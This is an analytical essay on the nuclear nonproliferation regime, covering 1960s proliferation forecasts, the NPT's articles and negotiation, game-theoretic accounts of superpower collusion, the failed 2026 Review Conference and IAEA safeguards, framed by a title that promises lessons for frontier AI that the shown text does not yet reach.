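# The nuclear nonproliferation regime as a lasting restriction of technology to a few states, and what it suggests for frontier AI

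## Nuclear-armed states: the 1960s forecasts and what happened

The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections, trade rules, alliances and threats that governments use to try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Its central treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, which use accounting, cameras, seals and inspections to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. States that export nuclear technology have agreed on supplier controls, which limit what they will sell and to whom. The United States has given its allies security guarantees, which are promises to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and these give the allies less reason to build their own. Some states that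 pursued nuclear weapons anyway have faced sanctions, sabotage or bombing.

Scholars often use "the regime" to mean only the treaty and the bodies around it. The wider sense, which includes alliances and force, is more useful for asking why so few states have the bomb, because in the narrower sense the treaty gets credit for what the alliances did.

Nine states are nuclear-armed in 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The NPT recognises only the first five, which tested before 1967, as nuclear-weapon states. In 1963 President Kennedy thought there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. People who credit the nonproliferation regime usually start from the gap between that forecast and the actual number, as do people who see the regime as a precedent for confining the most capable AI models to a few holders.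 How strong this evidence is depends on how officials arrived at the forecast and what they did in response.

### What a bomb requires

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a working design and a means of delivery. The design was the main secret in 1945, but it has become less secret since. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) already described a wide diffusion of the basic knowledge and skills. For delivery, an aircraft the state already owns may be enough, but the report said the cost of a serious force with modern missiles could become "astronomic". It estimated that a minimal programme, making one or two small weapons a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion and $20–30 million a year after that.

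The hard part of building a nuclear weapon is obtaining fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, neither of which can be mined. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. Separating the two, a process called enrichment, takes a large, precisely engineered plant because they are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in mass. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons typically use around 90 per cent.

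The other route starts in a reactor. In any ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor, whatever its purpose, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Extracting the plutonium, which is called reprocessing, involves dissolving the used fuel and separating the elements chemically. This has to be done behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive.

Both routes to a bomb use equipment that also has a civilian use. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further, and the plutonium that a reprocessing plant recovers for reactor fuel can also be used in a bomb. The CIA's analysts noticed this early, calling the plutonium route a "well marked trail" whose first stretch is hard to tell from a peaceful programme. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) explains the pace of proliferation by competition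 among the sellers of nuclear technology. Enrichment and reprocessing matter most in that trade, because a state that has only reactors cannot produce the material for a weapon. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are also much rarer than reactors. Gheorghe counts 254 of them since 1939, compared with 774 research reactors and 671 power reactors.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argues that a power programme seldom ends in a bomb, and most states with reactors have never built one. But most forecasters in the early 1960s looked at equipment, and by that measure alone a great many states were candidates.

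### The forecasts

John F. Kennedy made the best-known forecasts of nuclear proliferation. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) recounts that in a televised debate with Richard Nixon on 13 October 1960, Kennedy remarked in passing that China might become a nuclear power, along with ten to twenty other nations. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, Kennedy, by then president, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that by 1970 there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four (quoted in Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). The full sentence included the condition "unless we are successful", which retellings often omit. For the 1970s, he gave a figure of fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers.

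*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces Kennedy's forecast to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had sent him on 12 February. McNamara named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow as the cost of a weapon fell by a factor of two to five. Adding the eight named states to the existing four nuclear powers gives twelve, so Kennedy's higher figures depend entirely on the additional states that McNamara thought could follow.

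McNamara estimated states' motives as well as their ability, which Kennedy had not done at his press conference. Here are McNamara's figures for nine of the states he assessed, as reproduced by Lavoy, with the outcomes added.

| State | Years to a first test (1963 estimate) | Motivation (1963 estimate) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high | tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | very low | no weapons |
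| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high | weapons by the late 1960s |
| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear | no weapons |
| West Germany | 4–5 | moderate | no weapons |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China | tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | low | no weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China | no weapons |
| Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) | over 10 | moderate to high | no weapons |

The ability column is almost useless for predicting which states built weapons. Canada could have had a bomb sooner than any other listed state except China, but never built one. The motive column is a fairly good guide. Of the four states with at least moderate motivation, two got weapons. India was the only other listed state to get them, and its entry carried a condition that was met when China tested. The table is small and omits Pakistan and North Korea, so it supports only limited conclusions.

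Forecasts made outside government were cruder. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research body, ranked countries by indices of technology and industry. By Yusuf's account, it concluded that twelve countries could make a few plutonium weapons within five years, and it placed fourteen more in two lower tiers because they lacked skilled people or money. Only four of those twenty-six ever built a bomb (France, China, India and South Africa), while Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which also built one, were in none of the tiers. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, linked the ability to build a bomb with the decision to do so, writing in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had so far resisted the temptation. Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, two British writers, agreed in 1962 that many states could build a bomb but thought the right incentives would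 hold them back. They were also wrong about some countries, since their examples of restraint included India and Israel, which both went on to build bombs.

Secret American intelligence estimates grew less pessimistic between 1957 and 1963. In 1957 analysts judged that up to ten countries had the potential to make nuclear weapons and thought it nearly certain that a growing number would do so within a decade. By June 1963, three months after Kennedy's press conference, they expected that "there will not be widespread proliferation" over the next ten years, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005).

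In that 1963 estimate, the CIA and its partner agencies again found eight countries, besides France, with the means to build and deliver nuclear weapons. Lavoy, working from a copy with the names blacked out, presumed that these were McNamara's eight, but a fuller release lists Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa. The agencies believed that only China had started a weapons program. They thought Israel would probably try "unless deterred by outside pressure". The other six had kept to peaceful work, though the agencies expected some to take it far enough to shorten the time needed to build a weapon. They wrote that political will and strategic aims would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. The agencies also thought China's first test would more likely come in late 1964 or later. China tested in October 1964, but it used enriched uranium, not the plutonium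 they had expected, so their forecast of the date was partly lucky.

The Chinese test renewed alarm about proliferation. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* describes an estimate from later in 1964, in which analysts expected an Indian weapon but still thought a Japanese one unlikely, partly because of domestic opposition. President Lyndon Johnson asked the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, led by former deputy secretary of defense Roswell Gilpatric, how to respond. The committee reported in January 1965 that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". Its members feared that if India or Japan built weapons, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and that it would then be unrealistic to expect Germany and other European states not to do the same. All this might begin "within a matter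 of months".

It did not. India tested nine years later and Japan never has.

### Ten states in eighty years

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them. Gheorghe counts seven new nuclear-armed states between 1945 and 1974 and two between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave its up, which left the total at nine. The count excludes Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. No other state has acquired nuclear weapons since 2014.

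The sizes of today's arsenals are estimates, because several nuclear-armed states publish little or nothing about them. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the rest were retired Russian and American warheads awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) explains that the estimates are based mainly on each state's known forces and on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced. The figures for India and Pakistan are SIPRI's, as reported in Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026).

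| State | First weapon | Usable warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | about 3,700* |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | about 4,400 |
| Britain | 1952 | about 600 together with France and Israel* |
| France | 1960 | (see Britain) |
| China | 1964 | about 620 |
| Israel | late 1960s, no acknowledged test | (see Britain) |
| India | 1974 | about 190 |
| South Africa | about 1980, no acknowledged test | none; ended its programme in 1989 |
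| Pakistan | late 1980s, first test in 1998 | about 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | about 60 |

*By subtraction from SIPRI's total and from the 83 per cent of usable warheads that it assigns to Russia and the United States together.

Some of the dates are less certain than they look. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons; Cohen and Burr (2006), in *Israel crosses the threshold*, describe evidence that reached Richard Nixon when he took office in 1969 that it soon would have them. India described its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion and declared itself a nuclear-armed state only in 1998. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, list this ambiguity first among five problems in the statistical study of proliferation. Gheorghe counts a state as nuclear-armed once it has either tested a device or assembled a bomb, and by that definition the number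 of new nuclear-armed states falls decade by decade. If only tests count, six states became nuclear-armed by 1974, none did from 1975 to 1990, and two did afterwards (Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006), so entry stops and then resumes after the Cold War. The total is small either way, but the choice of count can affect which treaty or policy the slowdown appears to match.

Up to a point, the nine nuclear-armed states resemble an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Entry is difficult, mainly because fissile material is hard to obtain. Each state considers some of the others when deciding how large its forces should be. Even those that are enemies share an interest in keeping newcomers out. In the middle of the Cold War, the Gilpatric Committee thought the Soviet Union probably shared the American interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

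The word "cartel" wrongly suggests that the nine nuclear-armed states sell warheads. A different and larger group of states, some without nuclear weapons, sells reactors and enrichment plants, and Gheorghe uses "cartel" to refer to these suppliers and their export rules. The nine are also very unequal, and they have not been united in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. Yusuf finds that outside help was a major factor in proliferation over the long run, and that it came from the superpowers and later from Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, all of them among the nine.

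### Poor forecasts and self-defeating ones

The forecast of twenty-five nuclear-armed states was never a careful estimate of what would happen without the regime, so the difference between that number and the actual nine can't simply be credited to the regime.

The 1960s forecasts may simply have been bad. Yusuf's review of sixty years of proliferation forecasts finds that they were far too pessimistic overall, especially those by independent experts, and that the early ones went wrong partly because they treated technology as the driving force when intent mattered more. If so, the intelligence estimate of June 1963 is a better baseline than Kennedy's forecast. It predicted that China would certainly acquire weapons, that Israel probably would, and that there would be no broad spread. Over the following decade only those two states acquired weapons, and India tested some months after the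 decade ended. Because the estimate was this close without the NPT, which did not yet exist, it leaves very little restraint before 1974 for the treaty to explain.

That argument is flawed, though, because the analysts took for granted the American security guarantee, which is part of the regime in its wider sense. They expected West Germany to keep to peaceful nuclear work, but added that German interest in a national bomb would rise if Germans came to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. Their forecast therefore cannot show what would have happened without the guarantee.

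Forecasts were still too high after the treaty came into force. Yusuf reports that in 1975 the CIA named ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Two of the ten went on to develop them. The analysts knew about the NPT, so ignoring it cannot explain their overestimate. A defender of the regime could reasonably reply that it kept getting stronger after they wrote. The main suppliers began to coordinate their export rules that same year.

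The other possibility is that the forecasts were sound predictions of what would happen without preventive action, and that the warning changed the outcome. Kennedy's proviso and the title of McNamara's memorandum, *The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement*, both suggest this. Kennedy's administration went on to seek a ban on atmospheric tests, proposed a shared Atlantic nuclear force to reduce German interest in a national one, and considered attacking China's nuclear sites. Some of the Gilpatric Committee's recommendations closely resemble later measures. The committee recommended a treaty against spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons, stronger IAEA safeguards, an agreement among suppliers to sell only under safeguards, a firmer defence commitment to Japan, and economic penalties ready for use against any state that decided to build nuclear weapons.

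Lavoy concludes that nonproliferation became a top American priority under Johnson and that proliferation slowed as a result. Lavoy has the order of events right, but asserts the causal link in a single sentence and doesn't consider whether Sweden or Italy would have built a bomb if the United States had done nothing. According to estimates at the time, most of the states in question did not much want one.

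In September 1985, American intelligence analysts attributed the smaller-than-forecast spread of nuclear weapons to both poor forecasting and later changes in incentives. The main reason, they wrote in a memorandum that Lavoy quotes, was that the incentives to acquire weapons had "not been as strong as once thought". They added that where incentives had changed over the previous decade, the change had almost always increased the drawbacks of a weapon and reduced the expected gains. Among the causes Lavoy lists are a stronger nonproliferation regime and a nuclear power industry that had lost much of its appeal. The analysts did not try to say how much each had contributed.

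Montgomery and Sagan reviewed the quantitative studies of nuclear proliferation available by 2009 and warned against applying them hastily to policy. Besides the trouble with dates, they found that the studies often used poor proxies for things that are hard to measure, such as the nonproliferation regime, and overlooked prestige and the power of bureaucracies. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policy makers shared one picture of the nuclear past and future, a "proliferation paradigm", which narrowed the policies they could imagine. If that is right, the agreement among gloomy forecasts from the 1960s may be little better as evidence than a single forecast.

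Walt Rostow, then head of policy planning at the State Department, suggested a more laborious method when the alarm was at its height. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, Rostow (1964) wrote that each government's leaders decide whether to build a bomb by making a political and military calculation, and that a policy to prevent it has to address the particular factors each government weighs.

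## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the superpower agreement behind it

Rostow wanted a policy fitted to each government's reasons for wanting a bomb. The treaty that governments signed four years later instead divides countries into two classes and offers the same terms to everyone in a class. The five nuclear-weapon states form the first class, and every other country belongs to the second, even if it tests a weapon later.

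### Who promises what

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* has eleven articles. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also promise not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them, though they may still help each other. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them, but the article doesn't bar them from helping others do so.

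Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards, including inspections, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, while the five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Every party, including the five, also agrees not to supply fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards.

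Article IV contains most of what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties able to share equipment, materials and knowledge promise to do so. The article mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing, and governments have argued ever since about whether the right covers them. If it does, a member can come quite close to building a bomb without breaking any rule.

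The states without nuclear weapons also get Article VI, in which every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline and provides for no inspection.

Article IX limits nuclear-weapon-state status to countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so no more countries can qualify. India, for example, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can block under Article VIII.

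The treaty is formally easy to leave. Under Article X, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain its decision to the other parties and the Security Council, but it doesn't need them to accept the explanation. Governments have proposed ways to discourage withdrawal, but Ford, writing in the *Fletcher Forum*, finds that almost nothing came of them except a non-binding Security Council resolution in 2009. The members may not even agree on whether North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, has fully left.

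### The West German question

The historian Leopoldo Nuti writes in *Article Review Forum 68* that the Eisenhower administration decided to share some of its nuclear weapons with European allies after the crises of 1956–57 shook NATO. By 1960, a congressional committee inspecting American bases in Europe found that American control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak (Maddux, 2017).

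Soviet leaders feared above all that West Germany would gain a share of control over nuclear weapons. This was the main obstacle when Washington and Moscow each proposed a draft treaty in 1965. The American draft left room for a shared NATO nuclear force, and the Soviet draft would have banned one. After the Johnson administration gave up on the shared force, the two governments agreed on the wording of Article I, which rules out giving West Germany control of a nuclear weapon but lets the United States keep its own weapons there under American guard. They presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

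A Soviet diplomat at the UN said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, according to a document that Nuti takes from the historian Balazs Szalontai. The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a German one could bring on a third world war. The Soviet government later acted in line with this view when it refrained from criticising India's 1974 nuclear test.

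Other countries were also watching West Germany. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb fairly quickly and did not want to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, quotes Erlander's hope that a great-power agreement would spare Sweden the decision. A treaty aimed at West Germany therefore also removed a reason for other countries to arm.

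### Twenty-five years, then no limit

Washington and Moscow wanted a treaty with no end date. Switzerland objected in 1967 that states without nuclear weapons could not accept "tying their hands indefinitely", and West Germany and Italy also resisted. The compromise was a term of twenty-five years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) explains that the clause was meant as leverage, because the other parties could put the treaty itself in doubt if the five nuclear-weapon states had done nothing about disarmament by 1995.

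The early treaty was weaker than its later reputation suggests. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay on a history website, lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the states that stayed out. France and China also stayed out until 1992. Fifty-one states joined during the 1990s, including some new countries as well as South Africa, Argentina and Brazil.

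The United States campaigned to make the treaty permanent, but any extension needed the votes of a majority of all the parties, not just of those attending. Only 84 of the 140 parties had attended the 1990 review conference. With the same turnout, 71 of the 84 would have had to vote in favour. American officials thought they could persuade most of the absentees to back them, so they proposed moving the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small countries keep diplomatic missions. The other parties agreed.

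On 11 May 1995, a conference of the treaty's members extended it indefinitely without a vote. Indonesia had wanted rolling terms of twenty-five years, arguing that a permanent treaty would divide the world permanently into haves and have-nots. Nigeria had wanted one fixed term and Venezuela just five years. Vice President Al Gore led the American delegation, which had 58 members, up from 25 in 1985. President Clinton sent tough messages to Egypt and to Mexico, whose ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, led the resistance to indefinite extension. Shortly before the conference, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had pointed out that an American aid package had saved Mexico's economy from collapse.

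The doubters got a stronger review process, a statement of disarmament aims and a resolution urging a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Craig and colleagues regard these as face-saving, because none could be enforced. That seems slightly too harsh, since one stated aim was a ban on nuclear tests, and governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the following year (it has never come into force). But Craig and colleagues are right that members lost leverage, because a member that thinks the five have broken their word can complain or leave but can no longer threaten to let the treaty run out.

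### A bargain, a cartel, or both

There are two standard readings of the treaty. In one, it is a grand bargain in which most states gave up the right to nuclear weapons in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) argues that nobody could force the nuclear-armed states to disarm or force the rest to give up the right to arm, so only rules that both groups accepted could work. In the other reading, the treaty is a cartel of nuclear-armed states (distinct from the cartel of suppliers that Gheorghe describes), in which the superpowers imposed unequal rules on everyone else to protect their own position.

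*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to combine the two readings of the treaty, as a voluntary bargain and as a cartel of two superpowers. A voluntary bargain alone doesn't explain what happens to a government that badly wants a bomb, and a cartel of two alone would struggle to coerce more than a hundred countries.

The argument is roughly that most governments would rather live in a world where neither they nor their neighbours have nuclear weapons than in one where everybody does, and they will hold back if they expect others to. But a few governments want the bomb regardless, and each one that gets it gives its neighbours a reason to follow. The superpowers have to stop those few because no one else can.

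Stopping countries from acquiring nuclear weapons takes great effort, and it is risky for one superpower to try alone. If Washington punishes a country for its weapons programme, Moscow can offer that country protection and gain an ally. So the superpowers have to collude, both to share the burden and to keep each from exploiting the other's efforts. Even together they can coerce only a handful of states, perhaps five but not fifty. Enforcement therefore depends on most states complying willingly, which they do partly because they expect enforcement.

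Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' understanding "collusion" because the two reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and left certain other states worse off. They think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty as early as the 1950s but still saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. On their account, the superpowers changed their minds because France and China became difficult allies once they had nuclear weapons. Data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply support the theory's predictions. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

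Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA who reviewed the article for the same forum as Nuti, asks how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation. The superpowers had worked together to set up the IAEA by 1957 and to ban atmospheric tests in 1963, before the shift that the theory is meant to explain.

### Three prices for staying out of the club

Coe and Vaynman divide states into the willing and the unwilling. Verdier adds a group in between and asks what it costs to bring each state in. The model starts from two rivals, each deciding whether to build a bomb. Let *z* stand for the intensity of the rivalry, which is also what a state gains by being the only one armed and loses by being the only one unarmed. Let *c* be the cost of building. Each state's payoffs are then:

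| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State does not build** | 0 | −*z* |
| **State builds** | *z* − *c* | −*c* |

If *z* is bigger than *c*, each state does better by building, no matter what its rival does, so both build and end up at −*c* when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The nuclear-weapon states can change the result by offering a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threatening a penalty *d* for staying out. Joining and complying is worthwhile if *a* is at least *z* − *c* − *d*. With *z* at 10, *c* at 4 and *d* at 2, the reward has to be at least 4.

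Joining and then cheating must also carry a penalty. If *q* is the chance that a cheat escapes detection, this penalty has to be (*z* − *c*)*q*/(1 − *q*) + *d*. In the same example, it is 8 when half of all cheats escape and 20 when three-quarters do. Poor inspection therefore requires harsher punishment, which may not be available.

A treaty gives every member the same reward, so the reward has to be large enough for the most reluctant member, and the others get more than they needed. Separate deals can give each state just enough to agree, but each one has to be negotiated. Suppose three states would accept rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A single treaty requires 9 in rewards plus one negotiation, while separate deals require 6 plus three negotiations. The treaty therefore requires less in total if each negotiation takes more than 1.5 in the same units.

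Verdier shows that when negotiating takes a moderate amount of effort, the nuclear-weapon states do best with a mixed policy. States that lose little by complying get only the treaty. Verdier's examples include Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco, which had little use for a bomb and ratified quickly. States that would lose a moderate amount also get inducements or threats tailored to each. Most of these were allies with security guarantees. When South Korea planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, for instance, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. States that would lose the most, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, would demand more than their compliance is worth, so the nuclear-weapon states leave them out and punish them.

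Verdier finds the expected statistical relation between a country's compliance costs, the incentives it received and its decision to join. Some cases fit less well. Sweden is Verdier's example of a state for which the treaty alone was enough, but Erlander was worried about West Germany, and a model of isolated pairs leaves West Germany out unless it was Sweden's rival. The United States hardly punished Israel for staying out, and settled for asking it not to test or announce its weapons.

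The model also treats the nuclear-weapon states as a single player. That is a big assumption about the United States and the Soviet Union, whose cooperation Coe and Vaynman set out to explain.

### Did the superpowers collude because of proliferation?

Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but disagrees about why. The Soviet Union was catching up in the early 1960s and could strike American cities. Once both sides were vulnerable, sharing nuclear weapons with allies looked far more dangerous, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba reinforced that impression. Washington and Moscow needed a settlement in Europe, and to reach one they had to resolve the question of German nuclear weapons. Nuti sees the nonproliferation policy as partly a product of that wider settlement. France and China may have had some influence, but Nuti doubts that either was decisive.

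The Soviet diplomat's remark is good evidence for Nuti's explanation on the Soviet side. The American side is less clear, because China's 1964 test caused real alarm and the Gilpatric Committee recommended a treaty within months. The two explanations can both be partly true, but they imply different things about how long the collusion should last. If Coe and Vaynman are right, it should last as long as new nuclear-armed states would be a nuisance to both powers. If Nuti is right, it could end whenever the powers have a more urgent dispute, and Nuti's examples suggest that this happened repeatedly even during the Cold War. For example, the United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

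Craig and colleagues further complicate the theory of collusion by finding that nonproliferation did best when there was only one superpower. During the Cold War, a state that resisted nonproliferation could play the two superpowers against each other, but after 1991 it had no rival superpower to turn to. This finding can be reconciled with Coe and Vaynman. The United States needed Soviet help mainly because the Soviet Union could protect the states that Washington wanted to stop. For a while after 1991 no country could do that, but Russia and China now can.

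### The complaint of unfairness

India has objected since the 1960s that the treaty is discriminatory. The best-known phrase for the complaint, "nuclear apartheid", comes from an essay that Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, published after India's 1998 nuclear tests. Singh argued that five states call nuclear weapons vital to their own security while telling nearly all others to do without them. Craig and Ruzicka (2013), in *The Nonproliferation Complex*, add that neither superpower was going to disarm during the Cold War, and that leaders of non-nuclear states understood this would keep them permanently subordinate.

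The legal basis for the complaint is Article VI, which, read literally, requires only negotiation. The International Court of Justice went further in a 1996 advisory opinion, finding that the parties must also bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. No such negotiations are under way in 2026. Verdier leaves Article VI out of the model, remarking that the superpowers never delivered on it.

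In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing or using the weapons and makes no exception for the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT. It came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters wanted a plain prohibition in addition to Article VI of the NPT. They did not intend to replace the NPT, which they describe in the new treaty's preamble as the cornerstone of disarmament and nonproliferation.

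The nuclear-weapon states can reply that the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly six times as many as now. When the ban treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they would never join, because they believe nuclear deterrence has kept the peace in Europe and North Asia. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former American official, made a more careful defence in 1986, which Craig and Ruzicka summarise. Nye thought unequal possession could be morally acceptable on four conditions: the weapons are only for self-defence, their owners take special care to reduce the risk of use, other states keep their independence, and the owners take steps to rely on the weapons less. Nye thought the alternatives, total disarmament or a more equal spread of weapons, would have made nuclear war more likely.

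That is a serious argument, but it rests on premises that could stop being true. It was easier to make while arsenals were shrinking than it is in 2026, with China building up its arsenal quickly, France announcing an expansion and the United States threatening to resume testing.

Despite this resentment, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty in more than fifty years. Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt stayed in even after losing the argument in 1995. Most members apparently prefer an unfair treaty that keeps their neighbours unarmed to no treaty at all, and Coe and Vaynman's theory depends on that preference.

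### The 2026 Review Conference and the end of New START

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015, when the United States objected to plans for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022, when Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. They failed again on 22 May 2026, after four weeks in New York.

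According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the immediate cause of the conference's failure to reach consensus was one sentence in the draft, which declared that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and never put the draft forward.

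Even with agreement on that sentence, the document would have been thin. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first draft and the last, including criticism of growing arsenals, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The deletion of that principle bears directly on what the doubters had feared in 1995.

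Most members still agreed on some things. The United States tried to delete language supporting the test-ban treaty, but a large majority kept it in. Delegates also expressed general support for the NPT and its aims, and 116 states backed a joint statement on disarmament education. Members' legal duties don't depend on a final document, so inspections and the ban on acquiring weapons continue. The next review conference is due in 2031.

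The United States and Russia let New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear forces, expire three months before the New York conference ended. The two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). Cooperation to stop nuclear weapons spreading to other states had already broken down. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026), published just before the expiry, describes how Russia and China went from supporting sanctions on Iran and North Korea to obstructing them. China began to favour sanctions relief for North Korea in 2018. Russian cooperation began to weaken the same year, after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

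Countries can still cooperate to prevent proliferation after losing an arms control treaty. According to Chatham House, Washington and Moscow worked together to get an agreed document in 1985, even though their arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq a few years before.

In 2026, the five recognized nuclear states still share an interest in the treaty and the privileges it gives them. China's delegate still called it a cornerstone, and Russia's regretted that the final draft never came to a decision. Joint enforcement, which Coe and Vaynman consider essential, has mostly ended, at least when the offender is a friend of Russia or China. Petrovics thinks the two could resume it out of self-interest, because American allies near them might otherwise build their own arsenals. The Soviet Union had much the same reason for wanting a treaty in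 the 1960s, when the ally that worried it was West Germany.

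## Inspections: how diverted nuclear material is detected

In Verdier's model, the penalty needed to keep treaty members from cheating rises steeply with *q*, the chance that a cheat escapes detection. The IAEA's job is to keep *q* low. Its inspectors cannot stop a government from taking plutonium out of a store, but they can make it more likely that other governments find out before the plutonium is in a bomb.

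### From a declaration to the Security Council

Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement to meet its duty under Article III of the NPT. The state gives the IAEA the design of its nuclear plants and a list of the uranium and plutonium they hold, then reports every change. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the full procedures start only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they don't apply to ore. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use that its agreement allows, such as submarine reactors, but it must first make an arrangement with the IAEA.

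About once a year, a plant's operator takes stock of all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the result against the plant's records. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria. They also look down into storage ponds for the blue glow of used fuel, because a government that had removed fuel might leave dummy assemblies in its place. It might also falsify records, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

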